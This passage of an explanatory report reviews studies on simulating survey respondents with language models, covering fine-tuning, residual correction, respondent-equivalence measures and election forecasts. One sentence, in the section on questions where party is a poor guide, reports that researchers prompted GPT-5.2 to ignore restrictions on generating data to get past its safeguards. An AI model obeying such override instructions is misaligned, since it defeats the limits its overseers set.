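Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on particular data, lets researchers use foreign survey results directly. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models to predict what share of a country's respondents choose each answer. Much of the earlier work on cultural alignment, including a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, had scored models only on whether they picked the majority's answer.

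The training data came from 46 countries and 150 questions in the World Values Survey. One of the survey's results, for instance, is that 15, 29, 28 and 28 percent of people in Andorra are very, somewhat, not very and not at all interested in politics. During training, the model's probabilities for the options move towards such percentages by reducing

loss = Σ *h* × ln(*h* / *m*)

where *h* is the human share for an option and *m* the model's probability. If a model gave the first option 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the loss for the Andorran example would be about 0.65. Equal probabilities would bring it down to about 0.03.

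Cao and colleagues then tested the models on countries and questions left out of training. As a control, they replaced the country's name in the test prompts with a randomly chosen one. The table shows how similar the percentages predicted by Llama 3 8B Instruct were to the real ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, random country named |
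|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, eight African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Training questions, eleven middle-income countries | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| New questions, countries used in training | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| New questions, eight African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| New questions, eleven middle-income countries | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |

The gains from fine-tuning extended to new countries, and were larger there than on new questions. But 76 to 90 percent of each gain remained when the prompt named a random country. The model had therefore mostly learned how people in general answer such questions, and only a little that was specific to the country. For a question already in the training data, it could learn the typical answer from the other 46 countries, which is similar to Wang's average of neighbours. Cao and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour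 method, which generally did worse than the trained models, so fine-tuning probably teaches the model more than the typical answer.

Part of the gain also came from reversing a loss caused by post-training. Before fine-tuning, the base version of the same model had an average similarity of 0.765, compared with 0.613 for the instruction-trained version. After fine-tuning, they reached 0.812 and 0.823. A version fine-tuned and tested on the Chinese questionnaire reached 0.816, so language made little difference here either.

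The trained models also did better on the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, which they had not been trained on. Llama 3's accuracy in picking a country's most common answer rose from 47 to 56 percent in ten countries chosen for variety, and from 45 to 57 percent in the middle-income group. With or without the extra training, all the models' predictions varied less across countries than the human answers did.

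Czolgowski and Iyasele used fine-tuning more narrowly, to correct the worst errors on the question about God. They trained Bielik on other survey answers from the five kinds of people it simulated worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The error shrank for all five, by 16.8 percent overall. But the five kinds of people Bielik simulated worst, all American before the training, were now all elderly Chinese people.

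## How errors add up, and what a human sample can correct

Fine-tuning uses human answers to change the model. A researcher can also leave the model unchanged, use human answers to measure its error on the question being studied, and subtract that error from the simulated estimate. This requires a sample of real people, which simulated surveys were supposed to make unnecessary. Generating more simulated answers is cheaper but reduces only one part of the error.

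### Why more simulated answers do not help

The total error of an average over *M* simulated answers is

mean squared error = σ²/*M* + bias²

where σ² is the variance of a single answer. Only the first term shrinks as *M* grows. Hou and Wang use an example in which 45 percent of the population would answer yes and the model answers yes 50 percent of the time. The researcher calculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval from the simulated answers alone.

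| Simulated answers | Approximate margin of error | Root mean squared error | Intervals that contain the true 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 7.1 points | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 5.2 points | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 5.0 points | practically none |

The interval from 100 answers usually contains the true value only because it is so wide. With 1,000 answers, the interval narrows around the model's 50 percent and misses the true value about nine times in ten, even though the estimate itself is slightly better. The 5-point bias equals one standard error with 100 answers and more than three with 1,000.

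Asking the same personas repeatedly helps even less. If *K* personas answer *r* times each, the variance of the average is

variance = (*A* + *B*/*r*) / *K*

where *A* is the variance between personas and *B* the variance among one persona's repeated answers. For GPT-5-mini's simulated Europeans, described earlier, *B* was about a sixth of the total. On those figures, 1,000 answers from 100 personas are only about as precise as 120 answers from 120 different personas.

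### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Residual correction takes four steps:

1. Have the model predict the answer of everyone in a large file of people whose characteristics are on record but whose answers are not, and average the predictions.
2. Put the question to a small random sample of real people, and have the model predict the answers of those same people.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the sample from the average real answer. The result estimates the model's error.
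4. Add this difference to the average from step 1.

Suppose the model predicts 50 percent yes for the large file. In a sample of 100 real people, 47 percent say yes, but the model predicted 53 percent for them. The model's prediction for the sample was 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large file is 44 percent.

Doing the same sum in another order shows more clearly where the benefit comes from. The model predicted 53 percent for the sample and 50 percent for everyone, so the sample probably contains slightly too many people who tend to say yes. The human result of 47 percent is therefore probably a little high, and the correction lowers it by 3 points. The model's predictions are too high, but the excess is in both the 53 and the 50, so it cancels.

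Survey statisticians have used estimators of this type since the 1970s. A 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the modern version its name, prediction-powered inference, and sociologists also call it a "mixed subjects design". A later refinement adds a tuning weight λ, which sets how far to rely on the model:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for the large file) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) in the human sample

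With λ = 0 this is the plain human average, and with λ = 1 it is the four-step version. The expected value is the true average at any fixed λ, so the weight affects only the precision:

variance = (*V_Y* − 2λ*C* + λ²*V_f*) / *n* + λ²*V_f* / *M*

Here *n* is the number of real people, and *M* is now the number of additional people in the large file. *V_Y* and *V_f* are the variances of the real answers and the predictions. *C* is the covariance between the two, which is large when people with high predictions also give high answers.

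Hou and Wang work this out for 100 human answers and 900 further profiles, with *V_Y* = 0.25, *V_f* = 0.09 and *C* = 0.09. The best weight is

λ = *C* / (*V_f* × (1 + *n*/*M*)) = 0.09 / (0.09 × 1.11) = 0.90

and the variance is (0.25 − 0.162 + 0.0729)/100 + 0.0729/900 = 0.00169. The human answers alone give 0.25/100 = 0.0025. A survey without a model would need 0.25/0.00169, or about 148 people, to be as precise. Having the model answer again for the same 900 profiles does not increase *M*. More precision of that kind takes more profiles.

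The figures in this example imply a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and real answers, which is optimistic. In Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, the gain for a very large file takes a simple form:

equivalent sample size = *n* / (1 − *R*²)

*R*² is the share of the variance in people's answers that the predictions explain. An *R*² of 0.10 has the same effect as adding 11 percent more respondents, and an *R*² of 0.40 has the same effect as adding 67 percent more. The simulated Europeans' answers correlated with the real participants' answers at 0.28 at best, which gives an *R*² of 0.08 and is equivalent to 8 or 9 percent more respondents. People are hard to predict with other methods too. Wei and Zhu cite a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of earlier facts about each family to predict how children's lives had turned out by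 age 15. The best *R*² was about 0.23, for material hardship.

### What the correction requires

The guarantee requires the real people to be a probability sample, so that the model's average error among them estimates its error in the whole population. The large file must describe the same population as the sample, with the same characteristics recorded in the same way. If it leaves out recent immigrants, for example, its average prediction refers to a different population, and the correction leaves that difference in the result. Wei and Zhu add survey weights to both parts of the formula because surveys and census files rarely give everyone an equal chance of selection.

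The model must also not have learned from the answers used to correct it. A model fine-tuned on the same 100 people will predict their answers unusually well, so its error will look smaller than it is. Using one part of the sample for training and the other for correction avoids this.

Even when all of this holds, the result can be less precise than the human sample alone. With λ fixed at 1 and a very large file, precision improves only if 2*C* is greater than *V_f*. If each prediction is a single simulated answer, with the same spread as human answers and a correlation of 0.28 with them, the variance rises by 44 percent. A sample of 100 real people combined with the predictions is then only as precise as about 69 people alone. Variance compression, a fault in a silicon sample, does less harm here because predictions that vary less add less noise. Choosing λ from the data removes most of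 this risk, since a useless model gets a weight close to zero.

The corrected estimate also inherits any error in the human answers, such as the unreported benefits described earlier.

### Gains on real surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction on three questions with four small or mid-sized models. One question came from a US health survey in which 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten the day before, and the target was average daily energy intake. The other two came from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Each correction used 100 human answers. These are the results for energy intake, with the error as a percentage of the true average:

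| How the researchers obtained the simulated answers | Error without correction | Error after tuned correction | Change in equivalent sample size, λ = 1 | Change in equivalent sample size, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics in the prompt | 88% | 1.8% | −51% | +6% |
| Persona written from the person's earlier answers | 82% | 4.0% | −61% | +14% |
| Model fine-tuned on the same survey | 7% | 3.3% | −33% | +3% |
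| Model fine-tuned on opinion polls | 181% | 3.2% | −73% | +1% |

Reusing each person's answer from the previous day gave an error of 7.6 percent, so three of the four simulations did far worse than a method without a model. The correction brought all four errors below 5 percent. Most of this improvement came from the human answers, because the tuned weight on the model's answers averaged only about 0.15. On the political question it was 0.05, which makes the corrected estimate almost identical to the human average. The last column shows the model's own contribution, which at best was equivalent to adding 14 people to a sample of 100. On the two opinion questions, the tuned gains were between 1 and 6 percent.

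The simulation with the least error before correction produced one of the smallest gains, while one that was off by 82 percent produced the largest. The correction removes any constant error, so the gain depends on whether the model can tell people who eat a lot from people who eat little. Basing the personas on earlier answers probably helped the model do this, but it also limits the method to panels that have interviewed the same people before, since no census file records what people ate.

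In all the tests, the percentage gain shrank as the human sample grew from 50 to 200. This may be partly because fewer than 700 people had answered each opinion question, so a sample of 200 left far fewer people for the predictions.

Wei and Zhu ran a broader test on 83 outcomes from the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey, two long-running US surveys, using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey as the large file. Conventional prediction methods trained on survey data increased the equivalent sample size by about 7 to 12 percent for averages. Language models produced smaller gains. Gains were generally larger for health than for opinions, and for averages than for regression coefficients.

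A 10 percent gain is useful to a survey that pays for every interview, and it costs little once the census file and the model are in place, but it is far from enough to replace respondents. The language model's advantage is that, unlike the better-performing conventional methods, it needs no earlier answers to the same question.

### When invited people do not answer

Many people invited to take a survey never reply. To correct for this, *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* adapts a standard missing-data method to panels of simulated consumers. The model predicts an answer for everyone invited. The researcher then estimates each person's chance of replying and weights the model's errors for those who did reply by the inverse of that chance, so the error for someone with a 25 percent chance counts four times.

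The estimate is right on average if either the estimated chances of replying or the predicted answers are right. In simulations where one of them was right, the bias stayed below 0.03, but in some settings the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. When the chance of replying depended on the missing answer, the bias was about 0.23 and the intervals almost never contained the true value.

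The remedy requires a list of everyone invited and a record of who replied. A company that buys answers from an online panel may not have such a list, in which case the paper recommends leaving the simulated result uncorrected and not relying on it.

Hou and Wang suggest an honest way to report such a case. Suppose the researcher assumes that, among people of the same kind, the model's average error for those who replied differs by at most 3 points from its average error for everyone. That difference then shifts the corrected estimate by at most 3 points. Nobody can test the assumption with the data, but readers can see and judge it.

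### How many people a model is worth

Averaging the simulated result with the human one is simpler than residual correction. The difficulty is how much weight to give each. A common rule in statistics is to weight estimates by the inverse of their variance, which works when neither is biased. Hou and Wang show what happens when one is. The human sample has a variance of 0.0025, the equivalent of 100 people on an evenly divided question. The silicon sample has a variance of 0.0001 and a bias of 10 points. The rule gives the simulation a weight of 0.0025/0.0026, or about 0.96. The best weight takes the bias into account:

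weight = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0001 + 0.10²) ≈ 0.20

The naive weight, which accounts for the simulation's variance but not its bias, gives the combined estimate a root mean squared error of 9.7 points, almost twice the 5.0 points of the human sample alone. The best weight, which requires knowing the bias, gives an error of 4.5 points, slightly less than with the human sample alone.

In practice the bias on a new question is unknown, but a researcher can estimate how large a model's errors usually are on similar questions. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, turn this into a unit that survey teams understand. A model is worth *r* respondents if its mean squared error is the same as that of a random sample of *r* people:

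*r* = (variance of one person's answer) / (model's mean squared error)

The simulation in the last example is worth 0.25/0.0101, or about 25 people. Combining it with 100 real people at the best weight gives the precision of 125 people. This addition is exact when the human respondents are independent, so *n* people and a model worth *r* people are together worth *n* + *r*. An imperfect weight can still help. Compared with ignoring the model, counting it as any number of people up to 2*r* lowers the mean squared error, while counting it as 3*r* raises the error by at most 12.5 percent.

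Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. Most of the models estimated percentages for the whole population, and having them answer as a panel of sixteen personas instead brought no consistent improvement. The weakest model was as accurate as a sample of 6 respondents, and the best, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a sample of 23. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, a sample of 23 has a typical error of about 10 points. Using another population's real answer to the same question was as accurate as a sample of 10, which beat all five open models.

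On 250 questions from polls taken in October and early November 2026, after the developers had trained all the models, the range was 7 to 49 people. The higher figures probably reflect where the polls came from, mainly the United States and Western Europe. On the older surveys, Fable was worth 345 people for 21 General Social Survey questions and 13 to 79 for the other survey programmes, which suggests it had memorised some of the published results.

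These are averages, and the worst tenth of the questions caused half of the best model's squared error. A team that knows its model is worth 23 respondents on average does not know whether its next question will be one with a large error.

An earlier method, from *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025), uses confidence intervals to measure a model's worth. It starts with questions that people have already answered. For each question, it builds an interval from the first few simulated answers, then adds more answers until too many of the intervals miss the human results. The largest number of answers before that happens is how many to generate for a new question of the same type. This number also measures the model's worth, since it is lower for a model with a large bias.

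Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o did best on 385 opinion questions, where it was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' mistakes as well as their right answers, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. The 58 is not directly comparable with the later study's 23, because the two studies used different definitions, questions and models. When the later study applied a version of the earlier study's formula to its own data, it got values about half as large as with its own definition.

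Huang and Wang (2026), in *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, extend the method to samples that mix real and simulated answers. They use past questions to learn how many simulated answers a researcher can add at each weight before the intervals miss the truth too often. In their tests on opinion surveys, the intervals became substantially narrower and still contained the truth at the intended rate.

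Simulating up to the safe number requires no human answers to the new question, which is a big advantage over residual correction. But for both purely simulated and mixed samples, the coverage guarantee holds only on average across questions. Hou and Wang point out that if the intervals contain the truth 99 percent of the time for nine questions in ten and 59 percent of the time for the tenth, the average is still 95 percent. The guarantee also requires the new question to be like the old ones.

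Pooling model answers with human answers suits small samples, while residual correction suits large ones. Pooling in a model equivalent to 23 respondents more than doubles the effective size of a sample of 20 people but adds only about 2 percent to a sample of 1,000. Residual correction increases the effective sample size by a percentage, so a gain of 8 percent adds fewer than 2 people to the small sample and about 80 to the large one. It also keeps the estimate unbiased for the question being studied, which pooling does not.

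### Models share their errors

The best combination of the sixteen models was worth 25 human respondents, and the best single model was worth 23. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the combination would have been worth 207. Adding a second model typically raised the stronger model's worth by 2.7 percent, about as much as Bang and colleagues gained by running the same model twice.

For two equally good models whose errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the worth of one by

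2 / (1 + ρ)

A correlation of 0.8 gives a gain of 11 percent. GPT and Claude models of similar strength had error correlations between 0.68 and 0.81, although rival companies built them. The models may all have learned from much the same public record and lack the same information.

A common check is to run a second model and see whether it agrees, but this misses errors that both models share. The two best models' answers were much closer to each other than to the human answers. When the best model was off by more than 5 points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

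The same overlap becomes useful when the researcher has some real results. A model that overstates support for a policy among all adults probably overstates it among young adults too. Suppose it predicts 58 percent for everyone and 66 percent for the young, and a real poll finds 50 percent for everyone. Adding the model's predicted gap of 8 points to the real figure gives 58 percent for the young, and most of the shared error cancels. If the two errors are equally large, this multiplies the worth by

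1 / (2 × (1 − ρ))

which is 2.5 at a correlation of 0.8. Below 0.5 it makes the estimate worse.

In a weekly US poll, using the overall result as the estimate for each of twenty demographic and political groups was as accurate as surveying 15 members of that group. Fable's own estimates were as accurate as surveying 27 members. The gap method raised this to 116, and putting the overall result in the prompt raised it to 163. Two features of this test may explain why the model did well despite the exaggerated group differences described earlier. It stated percentages instead of playing individuals, and the poll was mostly about politics around an election, when real differences between groups are large. The main test covers only one pollster's groups.

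Real answers to other questions from the same survey also helped. On the same polls, Fable was worth 31 without any real answers, and adding twelve more models raised this by 1.5. Showing Fable the published results of three other questions raised its worth to 38, and showing it half of the survey raised it to about 50. Recent results from other pollsters hardly helped. The largest gains came when the prompt included a question from the same set, such as the approval rating of another politician.

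Asking people every question and pooling the results with Fable's predictions worked better than interviewing people about half the questions and simulating the rest. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, the first approach was worth 81 respondents. The second, which put half the questions to 100 people each, was worth 72.

The results held up when Bang and colleagues settled their procedure in advance and ran it once on two later polls. The best model was worth 33, and eleven models together were worth 34. The limit on what combining models can add may not apply to models that can search the web or were further trained on survey data, since the study included neither kind.

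### Training on domestic survey data

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tested training on survey data as a remedy within a single country. The training set has 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, with the share of people in each of 22 groups who chose each answer. The researchers trained four open base models to reproduce those shares, much as Cao and colleagues did with countries.

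They then tested the models on questions from other waves of the panel and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They measured how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the human ones. On the panel questions, giving every option an equal share scores 0.178, and a second sample of the same people scores 0.031. The best prompt for Llama 3 70B scored 0.138, and fine-tuning lowered this to 0.094. Fine-tuning reduced the score by 32 to 42 percent across all four models and both tests. This is a large improvement, but the best result is still three times the score of the second human sample.

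The improvement carried over to groups that were not in the training data, such as age groups. For Llama 2 7B, training closed about 47 percent of the gap to the human floor for groups in the training data and 43 to 45 percent for new ones. The model also seems to have learned how groups differ. It was trained on only two of six education levels, yet its answers for the other four changed from level to level in a pattern similar to the human one, unlike the untrained model's answers.

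More data of the same kind will probably not close the gap. A quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that a set 25 times larger, about 80,000 questions, would bring one of the models to 0.07, still more than twice the floor.

Training on opinion polls also doesn't prepare a model for every survey. The worst result in Krsteski and colleagues' table, an error of 181 percent on energy intake, came from a model trained on the same training set. The training questions were all multiple choice, while the diet survey asked for a list of foods and amounts.

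A team with human answers from its own survey has to divide them between training and correction. With 1,000 answers about diet, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error when they used 20 percent for training and kept the rest for correction. Larger training shares improved precision slightly but increased the error. They present this split as a rough guide, because it comes from one question in one survey.

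### The data file stays wrong

Residual correction adjusts one estimate and leaves the simulated answers unchanged, so a colleague who calculates something else from the data file gets an uncorrected result. Each new statistic needs its own correction, with its own human answers. An average for one group needs real people from that group, and a random sample of 100 adults may include only a dozen of them. A regression coefficient needs a version of the formula that corrects the regression's equations, and the gains are usually smaller.

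Adding the same correction to every row of the file can fix the overall average, but not the differences between groups. Suppose a model puts men's energy intake 200 kilocalories too low and women's 100 too high, in equal numbers. The overall average is 50 too low, so the researcher adds 50 to everyone. The average is now right and the men's error has shrunk to 150, but the women's has grown to 150, and the gap between the groups is still wrong by 300. Adding a constant also leaves the spread of the answers and the correlations between questions unchanged, so it doesn't fix variance compression or opinions that fit together too well.

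Krsteski and colleagues saw this in their diet data when they shifted every answer towards the corrected average. The error fell in six of seven subgroups, by 34 to 49 percent, but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. A team that checked only the overall average would have missed that the data had become less accurate for half of the population.

Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, try to correct the answers themselves. They ask the model the same question several times for each person, then feed all the answers, the question and the person's profile into a small neural network trained on real answers. Most earlier methods used a single simulated answer, so they could not measure how much the model's answers vary. In their tests, the error for individuals was lower than the uncorrected model's by 24 percent on a large survey of digital twins,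 27 percent on opinion questions and up to 71 percent on school mathematics.

This changes the rows, but the network learns by minimising the squared error for each person, which favours guesses near the average for similar people. The answers can therefore again vary too little, although Jiang and Liu report that the overall distribution of answers also moved closer to the human one. Their method is designed to predict answers and gives no confidence interval for a population average, so a team that needs one must still set aside a group of real people whose answers the network has not learned from.

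## Forecasting attitudes and the results of experiments

Residual correction needs human answers to the question a researcher is studying, and a forecaster has none. Either the survey has not gone into the field yet or nobody intends to run it, so the simulated answers have to stand alone. How well they do depends heavily on the kind of forecast. Four kinds often go under the same name:

- A familiar poll number, such as the share of Americans who approve of the president. Pollsters have published this figure thousands of times.
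- The answers to a new question, such as whether people want to limit local zoning rules.
- A change over time, such as how far approval has moved since the spring.
- A treatment effect, which is the difference that a message or some other intervention makes in an experiment that assigns people to it at random.

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A measurement quantifies something that exists now, while a forecast concerns an outcome that has not happened yet. Recht finds silicon samples baffling as measurements but does not object to modelling itself, since an election can be predicted without talking to voters. By that distinction, a simulated survey is always a forecast of what a human survey would find. It should therefore have to beat other easy forecasts, such as last month's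 poll.

### Familiar numbers and new questions in one test

The polling firm Verasight, which sells human surveys and so profits if the method fails, has tested simulated respondents in a series of reports since 2025. The most ambitious test is in Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, published in June, which set out to build the strongest version of the method the team could manage. It had five steps:

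1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from the records of the 2023 American Community Survey, keeping each person's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. Add facts about the local area, such as its median income and its vote in 2020.
3. Predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits, using regressions trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews.
4. Give the profile to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and have it state the probability of every answer to 16 questions.
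5. Weight the results to match census totals and the political totals in the interviews.

The average error was 6.6 percentage points. For some of the errors, the table gives the size of a random sample that would be about as far off on average, assuming a question that divides people evenly. The average error of a sample of *n* people is about 0.8 × √(0.25/*n*), so an error of 6.6 points corresponds to 37 people. The conversion is rough for a single question, because chance can make any one error unusually small or large.

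| Question | Average error | Random sample with a similar error |
|---|---|---|
| Which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress | 1.8 points | 490 people |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 points | 360 people |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 points | 37 people |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points | 21 people |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 points | 19 people |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 points | 16 people |
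| The federal budget | 11.0 points | 13 people |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 points | 10 people |

The first two results are close to what a repeat poll of 1,000 people would give. Morris and colleagues attribute this to party, ideology and past vote, which account for over 95 percent of the variance in presidential approval and in voting intention for Congress. But the pipeline took those traits from human interviews, which would cost $65,000 to $70,000 to collect. A plain table of approval by party and past vote from the same interviews would probably have been about as accurate. The founding study had the same problem, because its backstories nearly revealed how each person voted.

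GPT-5.4 failed on the Venezuela question because the US operation there happened after its training, and it had no information about it. But statehood for Washington, D.C. is an old subject, and the error on it was more than four times the error on approval. Party predicts opinion less well on issues that most people rarely think about.

Errors were larger within the parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated parties were too close to an even split, whereas most other studies have found exaggerated party gaps. The elicitation method may be part of the reason. When a simulated Republican is "90 percent likely" to approve of Trump, the other 10 percent counts as disapproval in the Republican total. But the models that Chen and colleagues tested exaggerated group differences even when they gave percentages, so a client can't assume that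 the errors will go in a particular direction.

Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points of error to step 3 and the remaining 3.0 to the language model, because the predicted party, vote and other traits missed the real totals by about 3.6 points. That subtraction is doubtful. The 3.6 points are errors in the personas' traits, not in the answers to the 16 questions. Independent errors also add roughly as squares, which would leave about 5.5 points for the model (√(6.6² − 3.6²)).

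Having the model reason through each profile before answering did lower the average error, from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. The team also tried asking the model to research each question and estimate the national result directly, then shifting every persona's probability partway towards that estimate by the same amount on the log-odds scale. A shift of −0.5, for example, lowers a probability of 90 percent to 85 percent and one of 50 percent to 38 percent. This adjustment helped most on recent events. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that it changes what the system does, since part of the forecast no longer comes from simulated people.

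Using 5,000 personas instead of 500 reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect when nearly all of the error is bias.

### Questions on which party is a poor guide

Verasight's January report, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), covered a broader range of questions. Morris and Leff invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, asked 2,000 US adults to answer them, and had GPT-5.2 answer as each adult. The personas included each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote. Across 52 questions that allowed a single answer, the average error per answer option was 14.5 points. It was lowest for politics, at 12.1, and highest for health care, at 23.4.

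Those questions had about six options each, so the average option got about 17 percent of the answers. An error of 14.5 points is large on that scale. If the real answers to a six-option question split 45, 25, 15, 8, 5 and 2 percent, a forecaster who had no information and gave every option an equal share would be off by 12.2 points on average. The example is invented, and the real questions may have been more lopsided, but it shows why an average error should be reported with a baseline. The number of options also affects the size of the errors, so the 14.5 points here and the 6.6 points in the June report aren't directly comparable.

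Errors were smallest on questions that divide Americans by party. The error was 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests, 3.4 on whether capitalism works for the average American, and 3.8 on interest in visiting an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park. The model did well on the theme park question even though it was new, so newness alone doesn't make a question hard.

The largest errors were on questions about personal experience and on opinions that don't follow party lines. The forecast was off by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees and by 30 on whether people had received inadequate medical care. A persona's age, income and vote give almost no information about how that person's last hospital visit went.

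Ratto reports something similar from a much larger set of surveys. On some questions about access to services and other lived experience, the three leading models erased differences between groups that the surveys show. They also rarely identified which groups differed most. Simulated respondents are therefore a poor way to forecast who has trouble getting care, and using such forecasts to guide spending would probably be harmful.

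Simulated answers to questions that let people choose several options were so inaccurate that Morris and Leff left those questions out of the averages. GPT-5.2 tended to choose only one or two obvious options. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of the real respondents had picked.

Their prompt also had to tell the model to ignore restrictions on generating data, because GPT-5.2's safeguards inhibited answers about the attitudes of minority groups. Nobody can tell from the results how much the safeguards still affected the answers.

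### Pew's test

The Pew Research Center, whose American Trends Panel was the benchmark survey in several of the studies described earlier, ran its own test of digital twins. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) concluded that the twins do a poor job of estimating public opinion. Errors were especially large for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to the report's chapter on replicating public opinion, the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

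This agrees with Verasight on the main point but differs on the direction of the subgroup errors. Pew also has a stake here because it interviews people for its work, but its human data make a particularly good benchmark. It picks home addresses at random and invites people by post, so nobody can sign up on their own. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, says that panels anyone can join give about the same results as randomly recruited ones for all adults on questions like presidential approval, but can be badly wrong about young adults and rare behaviours. A simulation checked only against a panel anyone can join may therefore be wrongly judged accurate or inaccurate on young adults and rare behaviours.

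Kennedy gives two reasons why Pew doesn't publish simulated results. The first is accuracy, which Kennedy accepts may improve in time as AI does. The second is that a poll gives the public a voice, which a forecast of the public's answers does not, however accurate it becomes.

### Changes over time

A trend can be accurate even if every poll in it is biased. If the true values at two dates are μ₁ and μ₂ and the biases are *b*₁ and *b*₂, then

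estimated change = (μ₂ − μ₁) + (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

and a bias that stays the same cancels out. Pollsters rely on this when they repeat the same question with the same method.

Repeating a simulated survey is a poor way to measure change in public opinion. If the model, personas and prompt stay the same, the estimated change is zero apart from random noise, even if opinion has changed. If the provider updates the model, the estimate may change when opinion has not. Bisbee and colleagues found that the same prompt gave different results over three months, as Verasight notes in its latest report. To forecast real change, a researcher has to add new information, such as fresh human data or news, though live news did not help when Morris and colleagues tried it.

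An election is a hard test because voters' choices change from one election to the next and forecasts can be checked against a count of votes. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published in November, describes forecasts for 14 competitive US Senate races that the team froze five weeks before election day. For each state, the team drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight compared these forecasts, and polling averages from the day they were frozen, with preliminary returns as of November 5.

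| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error of the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing the average lean | about 6 points | about 5 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, since mean squared error is bias squared plus variance. About two-thirds of the simulation's disadvantage comes from the larger Republican lean that all its forecasts shared.

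An error in the margin is about twice the error in one candidate's share, so 8.3 points on the margin is roughly 4 points on each share. Individual polls of Senate races from 1998 to 2014, taken in the last three weeks of the campaign, had a root mean squared error of 3.7 points, so the simulation's error was not extreme. However, its personas were fitted to an election result and to current human polling on party identification, so it still depended on human data. The simulated respondents did no better than polls in these fourteen races, but fourteen races with a large shared error are too few to show that simulated respondents are always worse.

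The largest subgroup errors were among young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. The last election gives the least information about these groups. Tying the personas to the 2024 results may have made the 2026 estimates too similar to those results, although the test can't separate this from errors in GPT-6-sol's answers. As in the June report, the simulated differences between groups went in the right direction but were too small.

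### Why a treatment effect may be easier to predict

In an experiment, researchers assign people at random to a treatment, such as reading a message, or to a control group that doesn't get it. The treatment effect is the difference between the average answers of the two groups. A simulated experiment does the same with personas, and its error is

simulated effect − real effect = bias in the treatment group − bias in the control group

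Suppose 40 percent of real people support a carbon tax, and 44 percent do after reading a message about it. A model that puts the figures at 50 and 54 percent overestimates support by 10 points, but it correctly estimates that the message raises support by 4 points.

This may be why results from experiments have looked better than those from polls. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real treatment effects in survey experiments. According to Hou and Wang, the two correlated substantially, but the simulated effects were larger. A simulation can therefore help a researcher rank messages by how well they will work, but the researcher can't rely on the size of the simulated effects.

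A calibration slope describes the problem with sizes. It comes from a regression of the real effects on the simulated ones:

real effect = intercept + slope × simulated effect

A slope of 1 (with an intercept of 0) means that a simulated effect of 10 points predicts a real one of 10 points on average. Here is an invented case with five messages:

| Message | Simulated effect | Real effect |
|---|---|---|
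| A | 4 points | 2 points |
| B | 8 points | 4 points |
| C | 12 points | 6 points |
| D | 16 points | 8 points |
| E | 20 points | 10 points |

The correlation is perfect and the slope is 0.5. A campaign that only wants the best message will correctly choose E. A campaign that runs every message with a simulated effect of at least 8 points will run four, but only two will earn back their cost. If it knew the slope from earlier experiments, it could halve the simulated effects and choose correctly, which is a simple correction using human data.

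A slope below 1 doesn't always mean that the simulated effects are too large, though. In general,

slope = correlation × (spread of the real effects / spread of the simulated effects)

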